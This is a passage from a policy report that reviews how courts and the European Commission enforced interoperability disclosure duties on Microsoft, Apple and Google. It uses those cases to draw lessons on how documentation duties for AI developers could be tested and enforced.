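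For the first year and a half, the plaintiffs focused on the price and terms of the licences rather than the quality of the documents. They turned to the documents after receiving one complaint about missing information by January 2004 and another by April. They investigated and concluded, 20 months after the licences went on sale, that the documents needed "substantial revision" before firms could use them for a broad range of products.

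Microsoft rewrote parts of the documents to a 40-page specification worked out with the plaintiffs' experts, tested the new version with about 100 people at licensee companies and released it in December 2004. The plaintiffs thought it much better but still doubted that a firm could build a working product from it. But Microsoft wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments*, from January 2005, that it was "already confident" it had met its obligations. Sixteen months later, the company decided to start much of the work over.

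### Building software from the documents

The experts came from a technical committee that the settlement had created. Its three members were specialists in software design. Microsoft chose one, the plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff and had to let them study the Windows source code, but the committee answered to the plaintiffs. The states that had refused to settle had also refused a committee, and their judgment relied on a compliance committee drawn from Microsoft's board. They later hired an expert, Craig Hunt, who worked so closely with the technical committee that the court treated them as one body.

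From 2005 the committee checked the documents by trying to use them:

1. Its engineers took the description of a protocol and wrote a working program from it, known as a prototype.
2. Wherever the description was missing, unclear or wrong, they logged a technical documentation issue and gave it a priority.
3. Microsoft answered the question, corrected the document and sent the new version to licensees.
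4. The committee reported to the plaintiffs. They and Microsoft then filed a joint report with the judge, who held a hearing about every three months.

The test is demanding because writing a program exposes gaps that a reader can skip over. If a document says that a message contains a number but doesn't give its length, a reviewer may not notice, but an engineer writing the program has to stop and ask. The engineer can also compare the prototype with Windows.

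Licensees never received the prototypes. The plaintiffs explained in the January 2005 report that the prototypes had "no independent value" and that the engineers would develop each one only as far as they needed to judge the document. The committee planned to hire up to 20 more engineers for the project, at Microsoft's expense, and to finish within a year.

At the same time, Microsoft agreed to run a second check by building parsers, programs that decode captured network traffic according to the documents, and looking for messages that didn't fit. A parser shows whether a document describes each message's contents correctly, and a prototype also shows whether it explains what to do with them. Later Microsoft added a third check, a set of automated tests that compared the documents with the Windows code.

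### The 2006 rewrite

The committee made progress, but Microsoft's parser project, called Troika, did not. By October 2005, the project was expected to finish ten months late at best. Microsoft told the court that it had not fully appreciated the project's "scale, complexity, cost, and duration". The judge told the company to commit resources, "whatever it takes to make this work".

The parties agreed on time limits for fixing each defect based on its severity. Within two months Microsoft had fallen well behind, and unresolved issues were piling up. In February 2006 it offered licensees the Windows source code at no extra cost. The committee's engineers then began to look up answers in the code and to ask Microsoft only when they couldn't find one, but the backlog kept growing.

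In May 2006 Microsoft put a senior vice president, Robert Muglia, in charge of the documentation. He concluded that fixing defects one at a time was unlikely to produce satisfactory documents in the foreseeable future, and that Microsoft should rewrite large parts of them for readers "with limited knowledge of Windows". The parties agreed on a new specification and five delivery dates.

An internal audit in early 2007 then found several protocols that Microsoft had never planned to document, which delayed the rewrite by two months. The committee hired one consulting firm to review how Microsoft had run the audit and another to search the source code with software. Microsoft retrained more than 150 engineers and 50 general managers to look again. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2008), the code search led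 Microsoft to add six missing elements, and Microsoft's own review found three more obscure protocols. The review also found a protocol that could pass between PCs and servers only because of a coding error, which Microsoft planned to fix. Even with full access to the code and under court supervision, Microsoft needed several attempts to identify the protocols in its own product.

The rewritten documents came to more than 25,000 pages, five times the original length. The work also needed far more people.

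| Date | Microsoft staff on the documents, full- or part-time |
|---|---|
| July 2003 | 10 |
| March 2006 | 83 |
| May 2006 | 210 |
| January 2008 | 630 |
| June 2008 | 750 |

The original documentation team consisted entirely of writers. In February 2008 about 650 people were working on the documentation, of whom only some 60 were writers, editors or production technicians. About 320 were engineers and programme managers who created and reviewed the technical content, and another 285 or so were testing it. By 2008 many of these people were also working on documents for the European case against Microsoft.

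### Cooperative but culpable

The judgments were due to expire in November 2007. In May 2006 the Justice Department asked to keep Section III.E and related terms in force for at least two more years, citing "Microsoft's difficulty in improving the technical documentation" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment*, 2006). Microsoft agreed, and the expiration of those terms moved to November 2009.

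In October 2007 some of the states asked the judge to extend nearly everything else as well, until 2012. Microsoft objected, and so did the U.S. Department of Justice in its *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2007). In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly gave the states two years instead of five. The other terms, such as the ban on retaliating against PC makers that promoted rival software, were meant to protect products that firms might build with the documents. She thought those terms shouldn't lapse before the documents were ready.

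The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2008) describes Microsoft's conduct as in many respects "a model for parties engaged in complex and protracted litigation", because the company had negotiated over every problem instead of fighting. The extension was not a punishment. But the judge also found Microsoft "culpable for this inexcusable delay" and concluded that, in practice, it had never complied with Section III.E.

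She gave several reasons. Everyone had expected usable documents by February 2003. Microsoft had started with ten people and later admitted that it hadn't had the right resources or process. The documents it eventually produced didn't depend on any new technology, so Microsoft could have written them at the start. And the plaintiffs, through the committee, had found most of the problems, which Microsoft had not reported to the court itself.

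The praise and the blame are connected. Because Microsoft always agreed to a new plan, the plaintiffs never asked the judge to find a violation, and she never made a formal finding or imposed a penalty. The judgments allowed an extension of up to two years for "willful and systematic violations", but nobody invoked that clause. Being late brought Microsoft a longer period of supervision and a larger payroll, and I doubt that this was enough to hurry it. The company took almost three years to go from ten people to 83, then reached 210 in two months, when both the judge and the plaintiffs were openly losing patience.

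In the 2008 ruling, the court also expected complete documents "long before November 2009". In April 2009 the parties agreed that they needed at least 18 more months, again to ensure the quality of the documents (U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment*). The judgment expired on 12 May 2011, more than eight years after everybody had expected the documents to be ready. The Justice Department said then that the issues "have now been resolved" (quoted in CDRinfo's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expired*).

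### Few licensees

The documents were meant to produce competition, and very few firms used them.

| Date | Firms with licences | Firms selling products based on them |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 4 | No figure |
| January 2005 | 21 | 6 |
| August 2007 | 41 | 13 |
| February 2008 | 47 | 16 |

In February 2008 Microsoft had about 14 people working on the protocol documents for every licensee, and about 40 for every firm with a product. The early sellers included Cisco, EMC and NetApp. Their products had specific uses, such as handling storage or streaming video, and a survey by the states found that licensees tended to make products that complemented Windows. Six firms had bought licences for a general-purpose server, the kind of product that might have threatened Microsoft's monopoly, but none had made one.

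Price was the main obstacle only briefly. Microsoft cut its charges repeatedly and stopped collecting royalties in 2006. It also offered free help that few firms wanted. By February 2008, only 15 of the 47 licensees had accepted a technical account manager, five had signed up for the source code, and two had booked visits to a laboratory where they could test their products with Microsoft's engineers.

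Page and Childers conclude that most developers didn't need the protocols because they could use industry-standard protocols that Windows already supported, or install their own software on the PC and communicate with that. By 2008 many popular programs ran on web servers and needed only a browser. Nobody had measured demand properly before the judgment, though this would have been hard because firms couldn't judge the value of protocols that Microsoft hadn't disclosed.

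Microsoft told the judge that the web had already achieved the purpose of Section III.E. She replied that this did not make the documents irrelevant, since new products could add to whatever the web had done. She also refused to treat the lack of a rival server as a failure, because the judgment had set no target for the number or type of products. But she accepted that opportunities had been lost because of the delay and that the court could not recreate them.

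It is hard to tell from the licence numbers whether bad documents or weak demand kept firms away. The number of licences grew by about 11 a year between July 2003 and January 2005, by eight a year from then to August 2007, and by six in the next six months. If bad documents had been the main obstacle, rewriting them should have brought a rush of new licensees, and it didn't. But the rewrite came four to five years late, and firms that had wanted the protocols in 2003 had probably found an alternative by then.

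In February 2008 Microsoft put all the documents on its public website, free and without a licence, and by June people had downloaded parts of them more than 146,000 times. This suggests more interest than the licences do. Some people may have downloaded them only out of curiosity, but some developers who wouldn't sign a contract with Microsoft were probably willing to read the documents online. The Justice Department later credited the case with changing "the competitive landscape" (U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011)). That claim covers the whole judgment, and the licence figures don't link it to the documents.

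### How good the documents had to be

The judge wanted documentation that was "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable". Page and Childers accept the last three words but object to the way the plaintiffs measured them. In practice, they argue, Microsoft would comply only when the committee's tests produced no more issues, and with 25,000 pages that day might never come. (Among the people they thank is David Heiner, a lawyer who represented Microsoft in the case.)

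They compare the project with a company writing a development kit, the package of tools and instructions that helps outsiders write software for its products. Such a company asks customers what they need, drops features that cost more than they are worth, and sets a release date. It ships the kit with known defects and repairs the ones customers report. The Microsoft project lacked these limits. The committee chose what to test, the plaintiffs decided when the documents passed, and Microsoft paid for everything. If the documents weren't ready when the judgment was due to end, the court could extend it.

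The list of open issues in the rewritten documents supports part of this criticism.

| Who found the issue | Open at the end of December 2007 | Open at the end of January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, priority 1 | 95 | 98 |
| Committee, priority 2 | 229 | 237 |
| Committee, priority 3 | 128 | 114 |
| Committee, in the overview documents | 110 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 370 | 355 |
| Total | 932 | 876 |

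Only eight of the 876 issues came from licensees, and these are included in Microsoft's row. In June 2008, 12 of 1,276 did. Microsoft's support staff answered most questions from licensees without logging an issue, and the company said it knew of no firm that had been unable to use a protocol because of flaws in the documents. The plaintiffs did not contradict this.

Page and Childers would therefore have asked whether Microsoft was solving the problems of developers building real products. The judge and the committee could have monitored the questions that arrived through technical support and a public web forum. Page and Childers expected the best evidence to come from Samba, a project that makes server software compatible with Windows and had obtained a licence after the European case. Its programmers understood the protocols well and would certainly complain if a document was wrong. In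 Europe, Page and Childers note, the Commission had already accepted documents that were good enough to base a software project on, provided that Microsoft kept correcting them.

A count of customer questions is weak evidence against the court's side, because it leaves out any firm that looked at the documents in 2003, gave up and never became a licensee. The states argued that firms considering a licence needed the assurance of outside supervision. The judge called this argument "compelling", although she did not think it justified an extension to 2012.

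A competitor also shouldn't have to depend on Microsoft's help desk. If a document is wrong and the licensee needs support staff to explain it, the licensee can finish its product only by telling its main rival what it is building and waiting for an answer. An ordinary company that publishes a development kit loses sales if outsiders can't use it. Microsoft was writing for firms that might take its customers, so it had much less reason to make its documents usable. This is another reason the commercial pressures that Page and Childers want to borrow were missing.

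Microsoft's own work also showed that the defects were real. In January 2008 the committee logged 57 new issues in the protocol documents, while Microsoft itself logged 251. Microsoft had decided in 2006 to rewrite large parts of the text, and its audit found the missing protocols. Its assurances about the documents were unreliable. The confidence it expressed in January 2005 proved wrong, and in February 2008, a month after those issues were logged, it again told the court that the documents were "fully useable" and complied completely.

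The demand for perfection may also have been less absolute than Page and Childers suggest. In 2005 the plaintiffs said they expected the tests to leave the documents "reasonably complete and accurate", and in 2007 the parties used the phrase "substantially complete". Neither phrase means free of all defects. But nobody set a numerical threshold, such as how many serious issues could remain open or how quickly Microsoft had to close new ones, so Microsoft could not know when it had done enough.

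Microsoft and the committee disagreed over overview documents, which explained how several protocols worked together, for instance when one task used them in turn. The committee's engineers said they had found "time and time again" that they couldn't build the prototypes without this information. Microsoft thought the committee was asking for details of Windows that no licensee needed, but it gave way and promised 19 such documents by March 2009. The plaintiffs warned that the list might change.

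On balance, I think the committee was right to test the documents by building software from them, and Page and Childers are right that the process needed an end. Microsoft's licensees could have helped decide which defects mattered most, but they could not have replaced engineers whose only job was to look for defects.

### What Microsoft could keep back

Section III.J of the judgments let Microsoft withhold anything that would "compromise the security of a particular installation" of systems such as anti-virus, encryption or authentication software. The text gave keys and authorisation tokens as examples. Microsoft could also withhold information if a government agency lawfully ordered it to.

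The exception covered only the secrets that protect an individual customer's system, not the general rules by which such systems work. For security-related protocols, Microsoft could instead require a licensee to have a genuine business, a reasonable business need and no history of software piracy, and to submit its finished program to outside testing at its own expense.

Microsoft seems to have kept back very little on security grounds. One of the first prototypes the committee built, in 2004, was for authentication, where a company would most naturally claim an exception. The 2008 opinion gives examples of disputes under six other parts of Section III, from contracts with PC makers to default browser settings, none of them about security. The long delay came from badly written documents that Microsoft had agreed to supply.

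Security measures made the documents harder to use for a while. Microsoft first issued them in a protected format that opened only in Internet Explorer. Licensees couldn't add notes or bookmarks, and the search function was poor, so colleagues had trouble working on a document together. The plaintiffs objected, and in January 2005 Microsoft agreed to offer PDF files with extra software to protect them. Three years later it published the whole set on its website, which it probably would not have done if the documents themselves had put its customers at risk.

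## Other interoperability orders: Microsoft in Europe, Apple and Google

The European Commission pursued Microsoft over much of the same period. Unlike the American judge, it fined the company for each day that its documents were inadequate. The Commission has since ordered Apple to open parts of the iPhone, and an American court has ordered Google to share search data. The orders differ in who checks the disclosures and in what a company loses if its disclosures are inadequate.

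### Daily penalties for bad documents

In 1998 Sun Microsystems, which made servers that competed with Microsoft's, asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make Sun's servers work fully with Windows networks. Microsoft refused. In March 2004 the Commission found that the refusal abused Microsoft's dominant position. It fined the company €497 million for this and for bundling a media player with Windows, and gave it 120 days to produce complete and accurate documents.

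Microsoft had to disclose the specifications of certain protocols but not its source code, according to a press release from the Court of First Instance (2007), the EU court that reviewed the decision and is now called the General Court. A specification sets out which messages a server must send and interpret, and a rival writes its own program to handle them.

Any firm that wanted to make "work group" server software, which handles shared files, printers and logins in an office, could ask for the documents. The order went further than the American judgment by covering messages between servers as well as those between a PC and a server. A rival needs both for its server to join an existing Windows network.

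Microsoft asked the court to suspend the order during its appeal, and the court's president refused in December 2004. The Commission then told Microsoft that the documents were incomplete and inaccurate. In November 2005 it gave Microsoft until 15 December to correct them and offer them on reasonable terms, or owe up to €2 million a day from that date until it did.

On 12 July 2006 the Commission imposed the first payment, for Microsoft's inadequate documents alone. It assigned €1.5 million of the daily €2 million to this failure because no rival could build a server without proper documents, according to its press release, reproduced in *12 juli* (2006) by ECER, the Dutch government's centre for European law. Microsoft had been in breach for 187 days, from 16 December to 20 June, so the payment came to €280.5 million. The Commission also raised the possible rate to €3 million a day from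 the end of July.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, replied in Microsoft's *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006) that no fine was appropriate, given the "lack of clarity" in the original decision and Microsoft's two years of good-faith effort. The Commission insisted that the duties were specific and had never changed. Smith had a point, since "complete and accurate" describes a result without saying how anyone will measure it. But Microsoft had seen every technical report the Commission relied on, so by 2006 it knew what the reviewers thought was wrong.

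The Commission charged Microsoft about a third of the maximum. EU law caps these payments at 5% of a company's average daily turnover, so the cap for Microsoft was then somewhat over €4 million a day.

The effect of the penalties is hard to judge. Microsoft more than doubled its documentation staff in the spring of 2006, when the European penalties were mounting and the American judge was also losing patience. The Commission accepted the documents about three and a half years after its decision, while the American case took more than eight. But the European order covered only file, print and user-administration services, and Microsoft had already begun rewriting its documents for the American court. The Commission also required only that the documents be good enough to build software from.

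### The quarrel over price

Once the documents were usable, the two sides argued over what Microsoft could charge. It originally asked for 2.98% of a licensee's revenue for the unpatented information and 3.87% for the patents. A firm selling €10 million of server software a year would have paid €298,000 for the unpatented information alone.

The Commission examined 173 unpatented technologies in the documents and found that 166 were not innovative, according to slides by Kramler (2012), a Commission official. Microsoft and its competitors also gave away comparable technology. The Commission concluded that Microsoft was charging for information that was valuable mainly because it was secret.

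In October 2007 Microsoft cut the price of the unpatented information to a single payment of €10,000. The Commission still imposed a penalty of €899 million on 27 February 2008 for the earlier prices. In its statement, reproduced by EUbusiness (2008), the Commission said that Microsoft had failed to comply for nearly three years after losing its request for a suspension.

Microsoft challenged the penalty, and on 27 June 2012 the General Court upheld the decision but cut the amount by €39 million to €860 million. It did so because the Commission had allowed Microsoft to restrict the distribution of open-source products until 17 September 2007 (Agence Europe, *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced*, 2012). The reduction was small because, in a passage that Courthouse News quotes, the judges found no sign that the effects of Microsoft's conduct would have been more than "marginal"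 if it had kept those restrictions and charged reasonable prices.

The original fine and the two penalties came to about €1.64 billion. More than half was for Microsoft's prices, and only €280.5 million was specifically for poor documents. Pricing matters for AI too, because Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to make their documents available but does not specify whether they may charge for them. Most developers publish what they disclose for free, so this is a small gap today. Under the test the Commission applied to Microsoft, a developer could hardly justify a high price for a list of its model's faults.

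### The trustee's powers

The 2004 decision also created a monitoring trustee, an independent expert to check the documents. Microsoft drew up a shortlist, and the Commission chose Neil Barrett, a British computer specialist. Barrett could give opinions on Microsoft's compliance on his own initiative or when a third party asked. Microsoft had to give him access to its staff, premises, documents and source code, and to pay all his costs.

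In its 2007 judgment the court upheld the Commission's findings and the fine but annulled these powers. It accepted that the Commission could hire an outside expert and share any information from its own investigation with them. But the Commission could not give its powers of investigation to someone who acted independently of it, with no time limit, and whom competitors could call in. It also had no basis in EU law for making Microsoft pay for this person.

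The Commission refunded the costs and from then on paid the trustee out of the EU budget. In March 2009 it abolished the post. Its *Commission Decision of 4.3.2009 on the deletion of Article 7* (2009) explains that the permanent arrangement no longer suited the EU's rules on public purchasing and experts on occasional contracts could provide advice of similar quality.

The court objected that the Commission had no legal authority for the arrangement. It did not find that Barrett had checked the documents badly, and the Commission had relied on his reports for both penalties. A legislature that wants an outside inspector for AI developers can avoid this problem by specifying in law the inspector's powers and who pays. The American committee never faced this objection because Microsoft had agreed to the committee in a settlement.

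### How Samba got the documents

Samba, a free software project rather than a firm, made the best use of the documents. It lets a computer running Linux or Unix act like a Windows server. Andrew Tridgell began it in 1991 as a doctoral student in Australia, by writing a program that captured the messages passing between computers and working out the rules from them.

By 2008, IBM, Apple, Sun and Novell were all using Samba in their server products, according to *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision* (Page and Childers, 2008). But Samba could not fully replace a Windows server running Active Directory, which keeps track of users and passwords across a company's network.

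The parties disputed in court whether documents could close that gap. John Shewchuk, a Microsoft engineer, argued in 2006 that Active Directory servers depend on one another so closely that each must predict what the others will do when one fails. He said the servers therefore need the same internal logic, and that a rival who knew only the messages they exchange could not build a server that joined them. He drew the group of servers inside a blue bubble. Tridgell answered that the protocols inside the bubble were the same kind as those outside it, and that the bubble really represented secrecy.

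The court's compromise was that Microsoft had to give only a general description of the algorithm and could leave rivals to write their own version. Microsoft later added notes on "Windows behaviors" to the protocol documents. These notes describe, in words or outline code, the Windows behavior that rivals need to know about. AI developers could similarly describe how a model behaves and under what conditions, without disclosing the training recipe.

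On 22 October 2007 Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, and Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed on the €10,000 price and on patent royalties of up to 0.4% of revenue. Samba still couldn't sign, because its licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the program, which is incompatible with a royalty on each copy. Carlo Piana, a lawyer for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), had already complained in *Commission to Microsoft* (2006) that Microsoft's proposals deliberately excluded its main remaining competitor.

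Barrett introduced the two sides, and the Commission pressed them to finish by Christmas. The talks speeded up when Tridgell suggested that Samba's engineers speak directly to Microsoft's, with the lawyers mostly out of the way. They signed on 20 December 2007, on these terms:

- A new nonprofit, the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation, paid the €10,000 and could pass the documents to free-software developers who agreed to keep them confidential.
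- Developers could publish the code they wrote from the documents, including comments explaining how it worked.
- Three months after stopping work with the documents, a developer could freely use whatever they still remembered.
- Microsoft licensed no patents, but it listed all those it claimed in the protocols and promised not to sue Samba's developers or users over any it had left out.

The patent list is the cleverest part. Microsoft bore the loss if it left out a patent, so it had good reason to make the list complete. Under most disclosure duties, by contrast, customers have to discover any fault the company leaves out.

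Samba also turned out to be good at checking the documents. Its engineers wrote tests from them, ran the tests against real Windows servers and reported the differences to Microsoft as errors. Microsoft asked for Samba's own test suite and received it. Eben Moglen, Samba's lawyer, predicted that better documents would help Microsoft's own engineers too.

In December 2012, five years after the licence and nearly nine after the Commission's decision, the project released Samba 4.0, which could run an Active Directory network, and credited Microsoft's documentation. Samba doesn't quite support the Commission's claim, made in June 2012 in a statement on MediaLaws, that its enforcement had brought to market innovative products that would otherwise not have existed. The project was sixteen years old when it got the documents and already had a prototype of the Active Directory server. The documents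 probably made the server arrive sooner and work better.

Page and Childers called Samba's licence by far the most important tangible result of the European case, but worried that the disclosures might go beyond specifications and let Samba clone Microsoft's product. They spoke to lawyers on both sides, and Microsoft's David Heiner told them, "Everything we sell, they want to distribute for free." Still, Samba was a capable reader and got more out of the documents than most of the firms that had taken licences under the American judgment. The American programme had not originally suited Samba because it left out the messages between servers and allowed royalties on patents.

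### A warranty, and the Teams commitments

When Microsoft settled another European case, about web browsers, in December 2009, it published a broader undertaking on interoperability, with a template for warranties. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* reports that companies could essentially sue if Microsoft failed to provide proper documentation. Free-software groups objected that the patent terms still shut out anyone who sold free software commercially. Even so, a customer with such a warranty is in a much stronger position than the benefits firm, whose developer offers its model "as is".

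The most detailed recent arrangement concerns Teams, Microsoft's chat and video meeting program. After a complaint from Slack, a rival, the Commission investigated Microsoft for bundling Teams with Office. In September 2025 it made Microsoft's commitments binding, without finding that the company had broken the law. Microsoft must sell Office without Teams at a lower price and let rivals connect to its calendars, files and user directories as effectively as Teams does.

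Under the draft that Microsoft offered in May 2025, its documentation must be complete and accurate, and Microsoft has 30 days to fill any gap that a rival reports in writing. Microsoft must also give a year's notice before removing a function on which rivals depend, unless security or the law requires it to act sooner. After consulting other companies, the Commission announced changes to the provisions on prices and publicity, but not to these terms.

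Microsoft's commitments again provide for a trustee, with full access to the company's records, staff and sites, at Microsoft's expense. A company can offer these powers even though the Commission could not impose them in 2004. The trustee reports after four months and again after six, then every six months for three years, and once a year after that. The interoperability commitments last ten years.

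If a rival thinks Microsoft is breaking its promises, it doesn't have to wait for the Commission:

1. The rival writes to Microsoft and the trustee, and the two companies have 15 working days to settle the matter.
2. The trustee then has eight working days to propose a solution, and Microsoft has five to accept it. If it accepts, it must make the changes within 60 days.
3. If mediation fails, the rival can go to three arbitrators, who can issue a preliminary ruling within a month of taking up the case and normally a final one within six.

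The rival needs only enough evidence to make a plausible case. If Microsoft produces nothing to rebut it, the arbitrators must find for the rival. If both sides use all the time allowed, a preliminary ruling should come about three months after the complaint. In the 2004 case, the Commission took more than two years to impose its first penalty.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns related to Teams* (2025) notes that if Microsoft breaks the commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without having to prove an infringement of competition law. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its 2009 browser commitments. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2013), Microsoft had failed to show 15 million Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers between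 May 2011 and July 2012. Microsoft had been reporting on its own compliance, whereas a trustee monitors the Teams commitments, which are too new for anyone to judge how well the trustee does it.

### Apple and the iPhone

The Commission no longer has to prove an abuse before it orders a company to open its products. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law, places duties in advance on a few very large companies that it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free and effective access to the features that its own products and services use.

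On 19 March 2025 the Commission issued two decisions saying what this means for Apple. The first lists nine iPhone features, including showing notifications, quick pairing and fast data transfer, that Apple must open in stages to other makers' watches, headphones and headsets. This requires more than documents, because Apple must build new connections and then explain how to use them.

The second decision is closer to our subject because it covers how Apple handles requests for features that aren't on the list. Apple must give developers technical information about its features, update them on their requests and justify any refusal. A developer that disagrees can use a conciliation procedure. Apple has about a month to decide whether a request qualifies and about two more to draw up a plan. It should then finish the work within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on its difficulty.

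Most of the eighteen months is for engineering, and it would be far too long to wait for AI documentation, as the model may have been retired by then. The useful part for AI is Apple's duty to tell developers what it is doing with their request at each stage. Under the Code of Practice, a benefits firm that writes to its model's developer has only a single 14-day deadline for a reply and no way to appeal against a poor answer.

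Apple objected strongly to the requirements, and the Commission replied that it was "simply implementing the law", according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products and Our Users'* (2025). iphonewalle's *Apple Appeals EU Digital Markets Act Interoperability Rules* (2025) reports that Apple challenged the requirements in the General Court on 30 May 2025, calling them "deeply flawed".

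Apple's best argument is about privacy. It says companies have asked for the content of users' notifications and the full history of the Wi-Fi networks their phones have joined, which Apple itself can't see. A watch maker that received every notification could learn from a text message that a customer was ill or behind on the rent. Meta alone had made 15 interoperability requests by the end of 2024.

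The law partly answers this objection. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. Data protection law also binds whoever receives the information, and users can decline to connect the device. Whether these protections are enough depends on how well users understand what they are agreeing to. But the objection doesn't apply to most safety documentation. Apple has to provide live access to its users' private data, while an AI developer can report how often its model invents a deadline without revealing personal information.

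Apple has also held features back from European users, citing the Act:

- It delayed Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on European iPhones until spring 2025.
- It had still not released iPhone Mirroring, which shows and controls the phone from a Mac, in the EU in September 2025.
- It released live translation through its AirPods headphones in Europe about three months late, in December 2025.
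- It withheld two location features in its Maps app.

Apple says it needs time to make such features work safely with other companies' products. Its critics suspect it wants European customers to blame the Commission. The translation feature arrived after a short delay, which fits either explanation.

In November 2025, Apple confirmed that it would stop European iPhones from sharing saved Wi-Fi networks with Apple Watches, instead of offering the same function to rival watches. A company can comply with an equal-treatment rule by removing a feature for everyone. A duty on AI developers to share every test they have run has a similar weakness, since a developer can comply by running fewer tests.

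The Commission has held firm so far. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that Apple asked to be excused from five of the technical obligations and that the Commission refused on 19 September 2025 because it saw no exceptional circumstances. On 8 July 2026, the General Court (2026) dismissed Apple's related challenge to being designated a gatekeeper. FSFE, which supported the Commission in the case, correctly wrote in its *Legal Corner* (2026) that Apple's obligations remained intact. But according to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges found Apple's challenge to the interoperability rule inadmissible, so they did not decide whether the rule is lawful.

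Apple's direct challenge to the request procedure, case T-359/25, is still pending. The court allowed FSFE to join it only in May 2026 (FSFE (2026)). If the case takes as long as the gatekeeper case, about 32 months, a judgment on the 2025 decisions would come in early 2028. Apple has to comply in the meantime.

### Google's search data

The orders against Google concern data rather than documents. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the same Washington court that heard the Microsoft case, ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share part of its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind its results, and some of its records of how people use those results. Google must also sell search results to rivals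 for a limited period, but it can keep its advertising data.

Only "qualified competitors" can get the data. They must meet security standards and pose no risk to national security. AI companies can apply as well as search engines. As in the Microsoft case, a technical committee helps the plaintiffs with enforcement. It advises on how Google should protect people's privacy before sharing data, and on the security standards for recipients. In December 2025 Mehta required its members to be experts in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security, and barred anyone who had worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months. The judgment lasts six years.

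This is a working example of disclosure to a vetted group. The committee decides what to remove from the data and judges whether the recipients can protect it, tasks that nobody needed to do for Microsoft's protocols. A developer that shared its record of successful attacks with selected customers would need someone to do both.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause the data sharing while the case continued. It argued that sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage rivals from building their own products. The government and the states filed their own appeal in February, and I know of no ruling on either appeal. A pause matters more for data than for documents, because a company can correct a faulty protocol document, but Google can't take back a record of what millions of people searched for.

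In Europe, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share anonymised data on rankings, searches, clicks and views with other search engines on fair terms. Google has offered a licence to this data since 2024. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, complained that Google's way of anonymising the data would leave out about 99% of search queries. Rare searches are the riskiest to share, because an unusual query can identify the person who typed it, but they are also the ones a small search engine most needs data on, since it already sees plenty of common searches.

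Reports of model failures raise the same difficulty. If a developer published only the faults that at least 30 customers had reported, it would protect those customers well but omit the rare failures that a benefits firm can't find by itself. A fault is easier to anonymise than a search, because the developer can describe the trigger in general terms and leave out the conversation.

On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do. One covers search data, including how much Google should share, how it should anonymise the data and whether AI chatbot providers can have it. The other covers the Android features that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can use and that rival assistants may also need. Google responded that Android is open by design, that it already licenses search data, and that more rules could harm privacy, security and innovation.

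The Commission had three months to send Google its draft measures and six to finish, which made its deadline 27 July 2026. I could not confirm what it ordered, so the table leaves the outcome open. This procedure is better than the one Microsoft faced. Smith complained in 2006 that the Commission's original decision was unclear. In a specification proceeding, the Commission first describes how the gatekeeper should comply, other companies can comment on the draft, and the Commission can fine the gatekeeper later if it ignores the result.

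### The orders compared

The first row of the table is the American judgment against Microsoft, with its technical committee.

| Order | What the company had to disclose or open | Who checked | Sanction | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US, 2002 | Protocols between Windows PCs and Microsoft's servers | A technical committee with access to the source code, which built software from the documents | Longer supervision; no fine | The documents took more than eight years, and few firms used them |
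| Microsoft, EU, 2004 | Specifications for work group servers, on reasonable terms | A trustee and outside technical advisers | Penalties of €280.5 million for the documents and €860 million for the price, on top of a €497 million fine | The documents were incomplete and then too expensive, and the court annulled the trustee's powers |
| Microsoft Teams, EU, 2025 | Connections to Office products, with documents that Microsoft must correct within 30 days | A trustee whom Microsoft pays, then arbitrators | Fines of up to 10% of turnover, or 5% of daily turnover for each day | Too early to say |
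| Apple, EU, 2025 | Nine iPhone features, and technical information for developers who request others | The Commission, with conciliation for developers | Fines of up to 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches | Apple withheld or removed features in the EU and went to court |
| Google, US, 2025 | Part of its search index and user data, for qualified competitors | A technical committee that also advises on privacy and security | Contempt of court | Google appealed and asked to delay the sharing |
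| Google, EU, 2026 | Anonymised search data, and Android features for rival AI services | The Commission | The same fines as for Apple | Rivals said the data left out almost all searches; final terms unconfirmed |

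## How a duty on AI developers could be tested and enforced

Most of the problems with these orders had little to do with operating systems or search engines, and could also arise with AI developers.

### What carries over from the Microsoft cases

In 2002 Microsoft had no protocol documents to hand over, so its writers had to work out the protocols from the source code. An AI developer starts with more information than that, because it tests its models before release. But it probably has no single file that lists each fault, what triggers it and what a customer can do about it. Researchers, support staff and incident reviewers will each know part of this. A regulator should therefore expect a poor first version, and it would get something useful sooner by asking for ten common failure modes than by asking for everything at once.

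Microsoft also told the American court twice that its documents were good enough, and outside engineers kept finding that they weren't. Developers will be no better at judging their own documents, and they have a commercial reason to leave out the worst results, so someone else has to test the documents.

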